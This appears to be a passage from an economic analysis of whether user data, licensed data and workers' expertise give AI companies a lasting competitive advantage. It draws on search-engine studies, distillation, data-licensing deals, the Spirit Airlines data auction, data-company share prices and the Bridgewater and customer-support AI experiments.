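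Rivals who agree on terms for sharing what they know can look like a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to clarify when antitrust law allows such agreements. The group would also need to include nearly every firm with the same knowledge, because a single outsider could teach the AI company most of what the members withhold.

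## Whether user data gives AI companies a lasting advantage

How much such a group could charge for its members' data depends on how badly an AI company needs it. Investors often describe a loop in which more users produce more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. A strong loop should put the company with the most users further ahead every year. If the loop is weak, rivals with few users can catch up, and the leader won't profit for long from its users' data.

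### Learning from every customer or from one

Economists use the term "data-enabled learning" for improving a product with the data customers generate by using it. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across customers from learning within one customer. Google Maps learns across customers, since data from each driver's phone improves the traffic forecast for all drivers. A smart thermostat learns within one customer, since data from a house improves the heating of only that house.

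An AI assistant could learn from the manufacturer in either way. If the AI company trains its general model on the engineers' corrections, other factories benefit. If it keeps a separate version for the manufacturer, the knowledge doesn't reach other factories, but the manufacturer will find it harder to switch because another company's assistant would have to learn the plant from scratch. In his conference slides *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) thinks that separate business versions are already solving the problem of leaks to competitors. He is less sure that a customer could take its history elsewhere, since the logs contain the AI company's answers as well as the customer's own data.

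In Hagiu and Wright's model, a leader and a newcomer compete for the same customers year after year. To a customer, a company's product is worth

s + f(N)

where s is what the product would be worth without any learning, N is the number of years in which the company has served the market, and f, the learning curve, gives the value that the data has added. Either company can sell below cost to win customers now, hoping to earn the money back once their data has improved the product. The newcomer wins if its s exceeds the leader's by at least

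Δ = (1 − δ) × the sum over j = 0, 1, 2, … of δʲ × [f(leader's N + j) − f(newcomer's N + j)]

Here δ is the value today of a dollar earned next year, and the two companies have the same learning curve. The sum compares the leader's future if it kept every customer with the newcomer's future if it took them all today. A big lead matters little if the newcomer would soon catch up.

If δ is 0.9, the newcomer has no data, and the leader has just enough data to be ahead by 6, then the shape of the learning curve determines how safe the leader's position is.

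| How data improves the product | Leader's lead today | How much better the newcomer must be in other respects |
|---|---|---|
| By 4 in the first year, 1 in the second and 1 in the third, then no further | 6 | 0.9 |
| Not at all for ten years, then by 6 at once | 6 | 3.9 |
| By 2 every year, without end | 6 | 6.0 |

If the learning curve flattens after three years, the newcomer closes most of the gap in its first year, so it can afford to lose money until then. If learning continues steadily, the newcomer never closes the gap and needs an equally large advantage elsewhere. The companies' curves may also differ, and a newcomer that learns more from the same amount of data can overtake a leader that has far more data.

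The newcomer's chances depend on whether it can pay to win customers. If every product has to be free, people who can switch at any time compare only the current products, and the newcomer's must be better by 6 in all three cases. This makes the market for free chatbots harder to enter than the table suggests, though a newcomer can still attract users by offering higher usage limits or features that the leader charges for.

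In the model, the leader profits from what it learns from users only while its product is better than the runner-up's, because it can charge extra only for the difference. If learning from factories has made its assistant worth 6 more than any other, it can charge 6 more, and the factories gain nothing from what they taught it. Once a rival has narrowed the gap to 1, the leader can charge only 1 more. The leader also earns less if each customer's data improves the product only for that customer, because customers who foresee being tied to it demand a lower price at the start.

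A product that learns both from its customers as a group and about each one individually can be harder to displace. Customers then want to choose the product they expect others to choose, because switching later would mean losing what it has learned about them. These expectations can keep a leading product ahead even when a rival would serve people better. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, nevertheless judge that these effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those that keep people on a messaging app their friends use.

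Other economists are more pessimistic. In a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller, more user data makes innovation cheaper. If a small company invests heavily in a better product, the leader can copy it at lower cost and regain its position. Investors expect this, so they never fund the small company, and the leader then has less need to innovate.

### Why the millionth record is worth so little

Suppose an AI company wants to estimate how long a certain bearing lasts, and individual bearings typically differ from the average by about 12 months. With n records, its estimate will typically be wrong by about

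12 / √n months

The error is about five weeks with 100 records, under four days with 10,000, and about nine hours with a million. Halving the error takes four times as many records. If the leader has a million records, a rival with 1% as many would be off by just under four days instead of nine hours, a difference too small for a maintenance engineer to notice.

But suppose the records cover 10,000 types of bearing equally. The leader's million records then give it 100 for each type, and its estimates are off by five weeks. The rival has one record for each type, and its estimates are typically off by a year. Each company has as much data as before, but the leader's advantage is now obvious to anyone who uses both products. The benefit of more data shrinks quickly for any single question, but much more slowly for a company that has to answer many different questions.

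### Amazon's forecasts and search engines' memories

Bajari and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, similarly found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved as the company accumulated a longer sales history for each product, though with diminishing returns. Adding more products did not improve the forecasts. If interaction data works the same way, a second year of corrections about dryers will improve a model's answers about dryers more than a year of corrections about lifts will.

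Search engines are the best-studied case, because they learn from what people click. When most people who type a query choose the third result, the engine can move it to the top. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied what happened when pressure from regulators led search engines to change how long they kept past searches. According to Slashdot's *Google, Bing, Yahoo Data Retention Doesn't Improve Search Quality, Study Claims*, Bing cut its period from 18 months to 6, while Yahoo went from 13 months to 3 and later up to 18. Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that these changes affected search accuracy, and concluded that historical data gives less of an advantage than people sometimes suppose.

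Chiou and Tucker's study had no outside funding, though they disclose that Google had supported other research by Tucker. The bigger limitation is that Bing and Yahoo kept receiving new searches while deleting old ones. A search engine that has deleted last year's searches but still receives millions a day is in a much better position than one that never had the users.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, came closer to testing a newcomer's position. In April 2020, they worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, which sorted a week of queries into five groups by popularity and drew 1,000 from each. Cliqz then ran the queries through the same algorithm with 12 different amounts of click data, from 0.1% of what it had to all of it. For 493 of the queries, people rated these results and those from Google and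 Bing without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving at about 20% of its data and were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, they were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. These rare queries, each made about once a week, accounted for 74% of the traffic. The experiment can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with enough data, because Cliqz had no more to add. It probably understates the value of data, because Klein and colleagues didn't retrain the algorithm on the smaller amounts. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

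### Better results, same market share

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested two parts of the loop: whether more data makes a search engine better, and whether a better search engine gains users.

To measure the effect of data, Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to follow 43,991 search terms for a year, all of them terms that Bing had not seen in the previous year. As searches for a term accumulated, Bing ranked its results better and people became more likely to click the top one, but each doubling of past searches added only about the same small amount. They estimate that with Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

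To test the effect of quality, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers. A browser extension made Bing worse for some of them by reversing the order of its results. These people rated Bing lower, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance. Trying Bing made much more difference. Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing when they were free to choose again. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

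In the simulations, giving Bing all of Google's click data leaves Google's market share unchanged at 88.9%. Making Bing everyone's default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would reduce that share by 15 percentage points. A market leader can evidently stay ahead for years with only modest help from its data, because most people never try an alternative.

Klein and colleagues concluded that a data-sharing requirement is necessary for competition in search, though probably not sufficient, whereas Allcott and colleagues expect it to achieve almost nothing. Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the search engines they studied. Klein and colleagues studied Cliqz, which had few past searches to learn from for most of its traffic, while Allcott and colleagues studied Bing, which already had many. Allcott and colleagues estimate that going from one past search to 5,000 raises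 the click rate by 6.1 points, but going from 300 to 1,900 raises it by only 1.5.

A query that is rare for one engine may be common for another. On Bing, queries with fewer than 100 searches in a year made up 38.7% of searches, about half the share that Klein and colleagues classed as rare in Cliqz's much smaller sample. The studies also measured different outcomes, and shared data could make a tiny search engine far better without many people learning that it had improved.

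Language models shorten this tail of rare queries somewhat because they handle unfamiliar wording well, but they can't work out from the wording alone why one model of dryer fails every spring. If the findings about search also apply to AI, user data should give an AI company little advantage on common faults and a longer-lasting one on faults that few people report.

### How closely other developers follow

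Abbott argues that the companies with the most user data aren't hard to catch, because open-weight models have almost closed the gap with the best closed ones on some benchmarks. That would suggest user data doesn't give those companies a decisive lead.

His figures date from early 2025 and may exaggerate how far the followers had caught up, because scores on an old test bunch together as models approach full marks. Abbott also points out that a lead in one use of AI needn't carry over to another, and that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Newcomers can therefore offer a decent product at a price they couldn't have sustained two years earlier.

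Open-weight models are an imperfect test of what a company can do without users. Their developers don't see the conversations when people run downloaded copies on their own machines, but they may still have plenty of users elsewhere. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also runs a popular chatbot. Benchmarks may also overstate how well the followers' models perform. They mostly contain questions that somebody thought worth testing, and the Cliqz experiment suggests that a company short of user data would do worst on unusual requests that aren't in the tests.

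### Distillation takes the leader's lessons too

Moonshot is also one of three Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of collecting millions of Claude's answers to train competing models. This practice, called distillation, lets a rival acquire what the leading company learned from its users without having those users itself.

Suppose an AI company has learned from corrections at 30 factories that a hot bearing after a belt change usually means poor alignment. A rival could copy the lesson in three steps.

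1. It writes thousands of questions about overheating machines, perhaps by having a model turn public manuals into fault reports.
2. It sends them to the leader's model and saves the answers, many of which recommend checking the alignment.
3. It trains its own model on the questions and answers until that model gives the same advice.

The rival never sees the factories' corrections, and the answers don't show where the advice came from. If the rival then releases its model's weights, any competitor of the 30 factories can download a model containing the lesson and run it in-house, and neither the leader nor the factories can withdraw it.

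Suppose being the only company with this skill is worth $2 million a month. A three-year lead would be worth $72 million, but a three-month lead only $6 million.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, distillation would have much the same effect as a law that forces the leader to share its data. Once the newcomer has matched the leader's learning, it needs only a slightly better product in other respects to take the market. The model also implies that a newcomer that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to sell below cost, so customers may pay more until the data is shared.

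A rival that trains its model on the answers of a leading model, a practice called distillation, gets only the knowledge its questions bring out, and a developer that knows nothing about rice dryers may never ask about them. Leading companies can also hide their models' reasoning, forbid distillation in their terms and close suspicious accounts. These obstacles protect rare knowledge better than common knowledge.

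Relying on a leader's outputs can also slow a follower's learning, as a Chinese technology company found when it tested its search suggestions. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports a 108-day experiment with 2.3 million of the company's users. The company normally mixed its own suggestions with some from the country's leading search engine. When it removed the leader's suggestions for some users, they clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often on average. The drop was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but about half that by the end.

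Lei and colleagues attribute the recovery to the company's own data, which grew faster once the company stopped relying on the leader. The company had fetched suggestions as people typed and didn't train a model on them, so this wasn't distillation. But the recovery suggests that a newcomer with a working product and some users can, within a few months, replace much of what it used to borrow.

Weaker companies could also pool their data. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) model firms that win customers by making better predictions. They prove that as long as no firm already has everyone's data, some exchange would leave every firm better off. In one such exchange, each firm receives just enough data to keep the ratio of its accuracy to its rivals' unchanged, so no firm loses customers to another. In a test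 on hotel recommendations, firms gained most when the task was hard or when they started with similar amounts of data.

AI companies would have trouble doing this with conversations if, like GitHub, they have ruled out sharing them with outside developers.

### Competing without much consumer data

ChatGPT has far more consumer users than Claude, yet OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely. If consumer data decided which company had the best model, Anthropic should have fallen well behind.

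Until August 2025, Anthropic also promised not to train on most consumer chats. By then, start-ups such as Windsurf had built their products on Claude. A company could evidently become a leading AI developer with very little consumer data, at least in programming. Anthropic then changed its policy, so it must have thought the chats were worth having. But a company may want data that improves its product a little without expecting a lasting lead.

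Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that the largest companies gain an advantage by combining data from many services and using what they learn in one to improve the others, which comparisons of single products miss. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 platforms, and people upload over 500 hours of video a minute to YouTube. Google trains on that video but tells other companies that doing so would break its terms. She thinks controlling where new data comes from and who may use it gives a company more power than owning a big archive.

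This is a fair criticism of the search studies, each of which covered one service. Google is among the leading developers, which fits her argument, but it also has far more money and computing power than most of its rivals.

None of these comparisons can separate the effect of user data from that of a large company's other advantages, so the data might explain all of the difference in model quality or none of it. Users also bring in revenue, which pays for computing power and researchers. Good models attract users, so the company with the best model may end up with the most data even if the data did nothing to improve it.

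Poor results would be just as hard to interpret. A company with plenty of users, money and chips could produce a mediocre model because of poor research decisions, even if its data helped. Experiments that compare two versions of a product inside one company avoid most of this problem, because both versions share the same staff and computers. Cursor's comparisons are the nearest public example, and its gains from users' reactions were mostly a few per cent.

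### What a weak moat means for the manufacturer

If user data gives AI companies only a small advantage, they have less reason to take it, which should reassure people who submit ordinary material. A company that has seen ten million requests to tidy up a spreadsheet learns almost nothing from one more, and would be foolish to break a contract to get it.

The manufacturer's failure records, though, describe machines that seldom fail, in detail that few other firms could supply. The evidence from search suggests that such data stays useful for training a system the longest. A company that understood diminishing returns would collect fewer conversations and choose them more carefully, so it would find the manufacturer's corrections more attractive.

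How quickly rival AI companies catch up also affects who gains from the knowledge. If the AI company that learned the alignment rule stayed ahead for three years, the manufacturer's competitors would have to subscribe to its assistant, and much of the profit would go to the AI company. If rival AI companies copy the rule within three months, every assistant soon includes it at no extra charge, so the AI company earns less and the manufacturer loses its lead sooner.

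The manufacturer also cannot expect much compensation. In the earlier illustration, it lost $25 million when AI shortened the expected life of its lead from 20 years to a little over three. An AI company that would earn $72 million from three years of exclusive use of the knowledge could cover that loss and still profit. A company that expects to earn $6 million before its rivals catch up could not cover it, so it will get the knowledge only if the manufacturer underestimates the loss or an engineer reveals the knowledge through a personal account.

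## What has happened to the value of proprietary data

AI companies sometimes openly buy private records instead of learning from what customers type, and these deals put a price on the data. If private data is losing value, we should see lower prices in these deals, lower profits at companies that sell access to databases, or little improvement in models trained on private data. By late 2026, investors had sharply cut their valuations of the database companies, but the companies' sales were still growing.

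### What AI companies have paid

The best-known deals cover news and online forums. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' discussions. The Wall Street Journal later valued OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, at more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. It put Amazon's deal with The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year. Most of this text was already available online, though some of it required a subscription. The AI companies paid for permission to use it and for a steady supply of new text, so these prices are weak evidence of what secrecy is worth.

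Licences are still adding to publishers' income. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that revenue at its news agency rose 12% in the third quarter, and trend.at's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026) attributes the rise to higher fees for using news to train AI. Even if licences account for the whole $25 million increase, they added only about 1.5% to the company's total revenue, most of which comes from lawyers, accountants and businesses.

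### The Spirit Airlines records

A 2026 sale came closer to showing what ordinary firms' records are worth. Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, shut down in May and put its business records up for auction. Google won with a $10 million bid. According to ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*, bidding started at around $5 million, Mercor offered $7.5 million, and a third, unnamed bidder also took part.

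Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that the Spirit data Google won included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. It also included about 30 million lines of code, as well as material on marketing, personnel and project management, according to George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026). The sale excluded 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty scheme records.

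The flight attendants' union went to court to stop the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the sale. Google then agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary and safety records, and identity documents. It also accepted an independent check that the remaining data no longer identified anyone. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

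Google's winning bid of $10 million for Spirit's 600 million messages and its code works out to less than two cents per message, even if the code was worth nothing. This price is weak evidence of what business records are worth in general, because Spirit had no business left to protect. A working airline would have to consider whether a model trained on its records might help its competitors, and would want payment for that risk. Google might also have paid more, since the price shows only what it took to outbid Mercor.

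The auction is also mild evidence that the promises in business contracts have some force, since AI companies would have less reason to bid for this kind of material if they could freely take it from their business customers' prompts. The evidence is only mild because an archive of colleagues working together for years contains things that prompts don't, such as how a project went wrong over six months and who fixed it. A spokesperson for Mercor told Business Insider that records showing "how real work gets done" were now among the most valuable material for training and testing AI, and Mercor had just tried to buy some.

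### Why a rising licence fee can accompany a falling value

A licence fee measures what an AI company will pay to use some data, not what the owner earns from having exclusive access to it, and one can rise while the other falls.

Suppose a publisher sells factories a database of equipment faults. It earns $10 million a year from subscriptions and $1 million from an AI company that trains on part of the database. Three years later, chatbots can answer many of the questions that customers used the database for. Subscription income has fallen to $6 million, but AI companies now compete for good technical data and pay $3 million. The publisher's licensing income has tripled, but its total income has fallen from $11 million to $9 million.

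The publisher may still be right to sign. If a rival would otherwise license a similar database, subscriptions might fall to $6.5 million anyway, and refusing would leave the publisher with that amount instead of $9 million. This resembles the trap in which one person's data reveals another's. A growing market for licences is therefore compatible with all three views of what AI does to private knowledge. Distinguishing between them requires knowing what happened to the owner's other income.

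### The fall in data companies' shares

Investors expected that other income to shrink. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Cowork assistant automate legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks. Oguh, Indyk and Masoni (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* that shares in companies that sell professional information fell sharply on 3 February. Thomson Reuters fell nearly 18%. Some firms with much less data to protect also fell, including LegalZoom, which sells legal services online and lost 19.7%.

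Much of the fall in Thomson Reuters' share price came before the plug-ins. The shares dropped about 22% in 2025, and by the end of 3 February they were down 33% for 2026. A holding worth $100 at the start of 2025 was therefore worth about $64 that morning and $52 that evening.

The investors worried mostly about substitution, and partly about customers cutting staff, which has little to do with data. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, pointed out that AI lets businesses do more with fewer staff, which threatens companies that charge per user. If a law firm halves its number of junior lawyers, it needs half as many Westlaw accounts, even if Westlaw's contents remain just as useful. Nobody in the report suggested that customers' prompts had leaked those contents.

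Some of the fear soon passed. On 24 February Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to several established companies' software, and showed how Thomson Reuters had rebuilt a legal assistant with Anthropic's tools. The same day, RELX's LexisNexis added Anthropic's legal plug-in to its product. Law Gazette reports that Thomson Reuters' shares then rose 11% and RELX's 5.5%.

### What the companies' results show

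The table shows the fall on 3 February alongside later results for four of the companies. The growth rates exclude the effects of acquisitions, disposals and changes in exchange rates.

| Company | What it mainly sells | Share fall on 3 February | Later growth in sales | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Legal and tax information | Nearly 18% | 10% in the third quarter of 2026 | 8.5% to 9% for 2026 |
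| RELX | Legal, scientific and risk data | 14% | 7% in the first nine months of 2026 | Unchanged: revenue and profit to grow |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% | 7.0% in subscriptions, year to August 2026 | 5.0% to 6.5% in subscriptions the following year |
| LSEG (London Stock Exchange Group) | Market data and trading | Between 6% and 12% | 5.1% in its data division, first quarter of 2026 | Confident of meeting its 2026 targets |

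The legal businesses, which investors had feared for most, did well. Thomson Reuters' legal division grew 9%. Koopman (2026), in *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm*, reports that RELX's legal division grew 10% as law firms made more use of its AI research tools. RELX (2026) had already reported in its half-year results that adjusted operating profit was up 9%, more than revenue, so deep discounts don't seem to explain its growth. LSEG's *Q1 Trading Update* (2026) shows that subscriptions grew 6.3% across its businesses, faster than in the previous quarter.

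Thomson Reuters raised its growth forecast for the year from about 8% after selling 51% of its print business and excluding print from the calculation. Its forecast for its three main divisions stayed the same, so the increase is less impressive than it looks.

Trouble would probably appear in renewals before revenue, because a customer who has found a cheaper substitute leaves when the contract ends. FactSet kept 91% of its clients, and more than 95% of its subscriptions by value, in the year to November 2025. Three months later, after the share fall, FactSet (2026) reported the same figures and a slight rise in users. Few clients could have left within four weeks of the plug-ins' release, so the next quarter's figures are more informative. In that quarter, retention by value stayed above 95%, and FactSet reported that renewed contracts ran 30% longer on average. Clients who expected AI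 to replace FactSet soon would be unlikely to sign longer contracts unless the price was very good.

The least encouraging figure is FactSet's forecast. FactSet reported 7.0% growth for the year to August and expects 5.0% to 6.5% for the following year. It reaffirmed that range in November, according to dpa-AFX's *FactSet Reaffirms FY27 Outlook* (2026). Companies like to set targets they can beat, but even the top of this range would be a slowdown.

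### How investors and the results could both be right

A share price depends on profits many years away. If a company will earn a profit of E next year, and investors expect that profit to grow at a rate g for ever, the company is worth roughly

E / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return investors demand. With r at 9% and g at 6%, the company is worth about 33 times next year's profit. If investors lower g to 3%, it is worth about 17 times next year's profit. Its value has halved without any change in what it currently earns.

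A cut of this sort in expected growth could explain share price falls as large as those at Thomson Reuters and RELX. Good results in 2026 are evidence against a sudden collapse in the value of private databases, but they can't establish whether growth will fade in the 2030s, which matters more to the share price.

Revenue also reflects the value of everything sold alongside the data. When a law firm pays more for an AI research tool, it is paying for the documents, the software and the model together. Levie's argument about complements implies that cheap AI makes good data more useful, which would explain RELX's growth. But the growth could also come from better software, and the results don't show what customers would pay for the documents alone.

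### BloombergGPT and the general models that passed it

Comparing models can separate the two a little better. If private data is valuable to AI, a model trained on it should beat a general model at the same work.

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, was early to train its own model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes training a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues) compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, a general model. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT did about as well as GPT-4 on a few other tasks, but few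 people afterwards thought that a bank or data company should build its own model from scratch.

The episode is weaker evidence against private data than people often assume. OpenAI almost certainly used far more computing power on GPT-4, so the comparison tested scale as much as data. Most of Bloomberg's financial text came from web pages that others could also have collected, and its own articles and other in-house writing made up less than 1% of the training tokens. Bloomberg mainly showed that a large collection of financial text from the web gives no lasting advantage.

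### Bridgewater's test

The hedge fund Bridgewater took a different approach in June 2026, training an existing open-weight model on its investors' judgements about documents. The documents needn't be secret. In one of its examples, the investors consider a Financial Times article about Donald Trump and Greenland irrelevant to American markets, but consider an article about his threat of new tariffs on China relevant.

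Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* covers six tasks, which Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* sets out in more detail. Thinking Machines is the AI company whose training service Bridgewater used. The model had to:

- decide whether a news article matters to a senior investor;
- decide whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading;
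- decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question;
- tell whether a regular research report contains anything new, and find the page where the new material ends;
- find where the boilerplate begins in a document;
- find where the boilerplate begins in an email.

The score was the share of documents on which the model agreed with Bridgewater's investors. They wanted at least 80% before relying on a system in their daily work.

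| Model | Help or training it received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT | A plain statement of each task | About 50% |
| The same general models | Instructions written by experts | Mid-70s |
| Best general model | Bridgewater's best instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model | No extra training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Standard training on the labelled documents | 73.5% |
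| Qwen3-235B | Bridgewater's improved training | 84.7% |

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies GPT 5.5 as the best general model. The trained model made about 30% fewer mistakes than GPT 5.5 and cost nearly 14 times less to run per task.

Expert help raised the general models' accuracy by about 25 points. The experts explained, for instance, that news of a small company's share sale is relevant to finance but of no interest to a fund that bets on whole economies, and they changed the task so that the model could label an article "relevant but uninteresting". The trained model's final lead over the best general model was 6.5 points. Much of what the investors knew could therefore be written down. A firm that writes such knowledge into prompts for a hosted model sends it to an AI company, whereas Bridgewater could keep the trained model's weights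 to itself.

Bridgewater first bought labels from people who weren't experts, but many were wrong, so models trained on them did poorly. To save its investors' time, it trained a model on these labels, tested it on the same documents, and had an expert check each label the model still disagreed with. Bridgewater had to make this valuable private data, and a rival with equally good investors could make its own.

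Even good labels weren't enough. With standard training the model scored 73.5%, well below the best general model. Bridgewater then made three main changes:

1. It alternated between tasks, giving the model a batch of one and then a batch of the next.
2. It changed the formula that limits how strongly each example can alter the weights.
3. It penalised the model for drifting too far from a "teacher", which was the best earlier version of itself.

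Without any one of these, the model scored between 72% and 75%, again worse than GPT 5.5 with good instructions. A firm with the same labels but a less skilled training team would have concluded that its private data was useless.

It is also unclear how much of the final gain came from investors' taste. Three of the six tasks involve finding boilerplate or separating it from new material, which most people wouldn't call a rare investing skill. The improved training raised average accuracy on all six tasks by 11 points. For the three relevance tasks, Thinking Machines reports a different measure, F1, which penalises both missed documents and false alarms. F1 rose only from 89% to 93%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern suggests much of the late improvement came from spotting boilerplate.

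The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that both companies had an interest in the result. The test also measured the models' agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not whether the investors' choices made money. The result is still fairly good evidence that in mid-2026 a firm could use its staff's judgement to build a model that did the firm's work better than a general model.

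### Other comparisons, and one that went the other way

Bridgewater got a similar result in August. According to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, a model the firm had trained to turn ordinary questions into database queries matched human accuracy and beat leading general models at a fraction of their cost. As with the June test, a weakness is that the firm was judging its own work.

In May 2025, Harvey, a start-up that makes AI tools for law firms, reported that seven general models had beaten its original specialised system on Harvey's own benchmark of legal work. When Harvey introduced the benchmark less than a year earlier, in 2024, that system was well ahead of the general models. Harvey responded by offering its customers models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI.

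The comparison was between new general models and an old Harvey system, so it doesn't show that legal expertise had stopped helping. A system rebuilt on the newer models might have regained the lead, but Harvey would have had to keep rebuilding it to stay ahead. Bridgewater may face the same problem. It found that GPT 5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT 5.2 on its tasks, which suggests Bridgewater's lead won't vanish quickly, but two versions are too few for a confident prediction.

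### Which data have kept their value

The companies report sales by division, not by dataset, so judging which kinds of data have gained or lost value involves some guesswork. Three kinds seem to have kept their value.

Market data seems to have done well because it needs constant renewal and, like the local knowledge Hayek described, is out of date before a model can learn it. Data that the law restricts also seems to have done well. RELX's risk division, which helps clients detect fraud and check people's identities, grew 8%, and a newcomer can't simply collect such personal records from the web. But restrictions can also hurt the owner. Spirit's passenger profiles might have been worth more than its emails, but they weren't part of the sale.

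The third kind is data built into the way people work. A lawyer who leaves Westlaw has to learn another system and trust its citations. Anthropic connected its assistant to the established legal products within a month after it alarmed their investors. Being part of customers' routines protects the seller's income, though perhaps more because switching is inconvenient than because the data is irreplaceable.

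Financial text gathered from the web has provided less of an advantage, as BloombergGPT showed. A specialised system that nobody updates can lose its lead within a year, as Harvey's did. Old records of ordinary office work had almost no market before AI companies wanted them, so Spirit's two cents a message may even be a gain.

The manufacturer's failure records could keep or lose their value, depending on which machines they come from. Records from machines still in use grow every week, and its engineers consult them during repairs, so they resemble the data that has kept its value. Logs from machines it scrapped ten years ago are closer to Spirit's emails, and the manufacturer might do well to sell them while there is a buyer.

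None of these figures isolates the effect of user inputs. Thomson Reuters' sales could have grown 10% because models learn nothing useful from lawyers' prompts, or because they learn a lot but growing demand for legal AI more than offsets the damage. Share prices reflect fears about every kind of competition. Bridgewater's test shows that a model can learn from private judgements when a firm deliberately teaches it, but not that a general model would learn them incidentally from users' inputs.

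Anthropic and GitHub began training on individual users' work by default but excluded business accounts, which may make a better test possible. Researchers could compare two similar databases, one used mostly by freelancers with personal AI accounts and the other by large firms under contract. If the databases' renewal prices had moved together before the change, then fell 8% for the freelancers' database and 5% for the firms', the 3-point difference would be a first estimate of how much training on inputs had lowered the price. Freelancers may also be quicker to cancel subscriptions when money is short, so researchers would need many pairs of databases before they could trust the result.

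## What has happened to the value of specialised skill

In the autumn of 2020, a large American software company began giving its customer-support agents an AI assistant that followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. An outside supplier had built the assistant on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on records of support chats. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by the best agents so that the model would learn habits those agents would struggle to explain, such as when to ask one more question before offering a solution.

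*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) still provides the clearest evidence that a model can absorb expertise from records of people's work. The study covered 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. Only two people ran the training sessions for the AI assistant, so members of the same team got it months apart, and the researchers could compare agents who had it with colleagues who were still waiting.

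Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

The least skilled agents went from solving roughly 1.4 problems an hour to 1.9. Suppose a top agent solves 2.8 an hour both before and after the change. She used to do the work of two weak agents and now does the work of about one and a half, so her employer has less reason to pay her extra.

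The weaker agents also began to write more like the best ones. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Messages by the same agent in consecutive months score only about 0.67, so the assistant closed around half of the gap between 0.55 and that benchmark. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond treat this as suggestive, since customers' questions also affect what agents write.

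Agents kept some of the skill they gained from the assistant. When it broke down, those who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than before they got it, although breakdowns were rare and the estimates are noisy. By industry estimates, 60% of support agents leave their jobs each year, so former novices may have taken some of what the model learned from the best agents to other employers.

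The best agents supplied much of the most valuable training material and gained the least from the result. According to an early version of the study, quoted by Gizmodo, they "are not compensated for these contributions". They could even lose money, because companies often raise performance targets when too many people meet them. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay.

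The records came from the company where the agents worked, and the study measured the effect on agents doing the same job there. It therefore shows how expertise can pass between workers through a model, but not that it passes between firms. Transfer between firms would have required the supplier to reuse the chats in an assistant it sold to another company.

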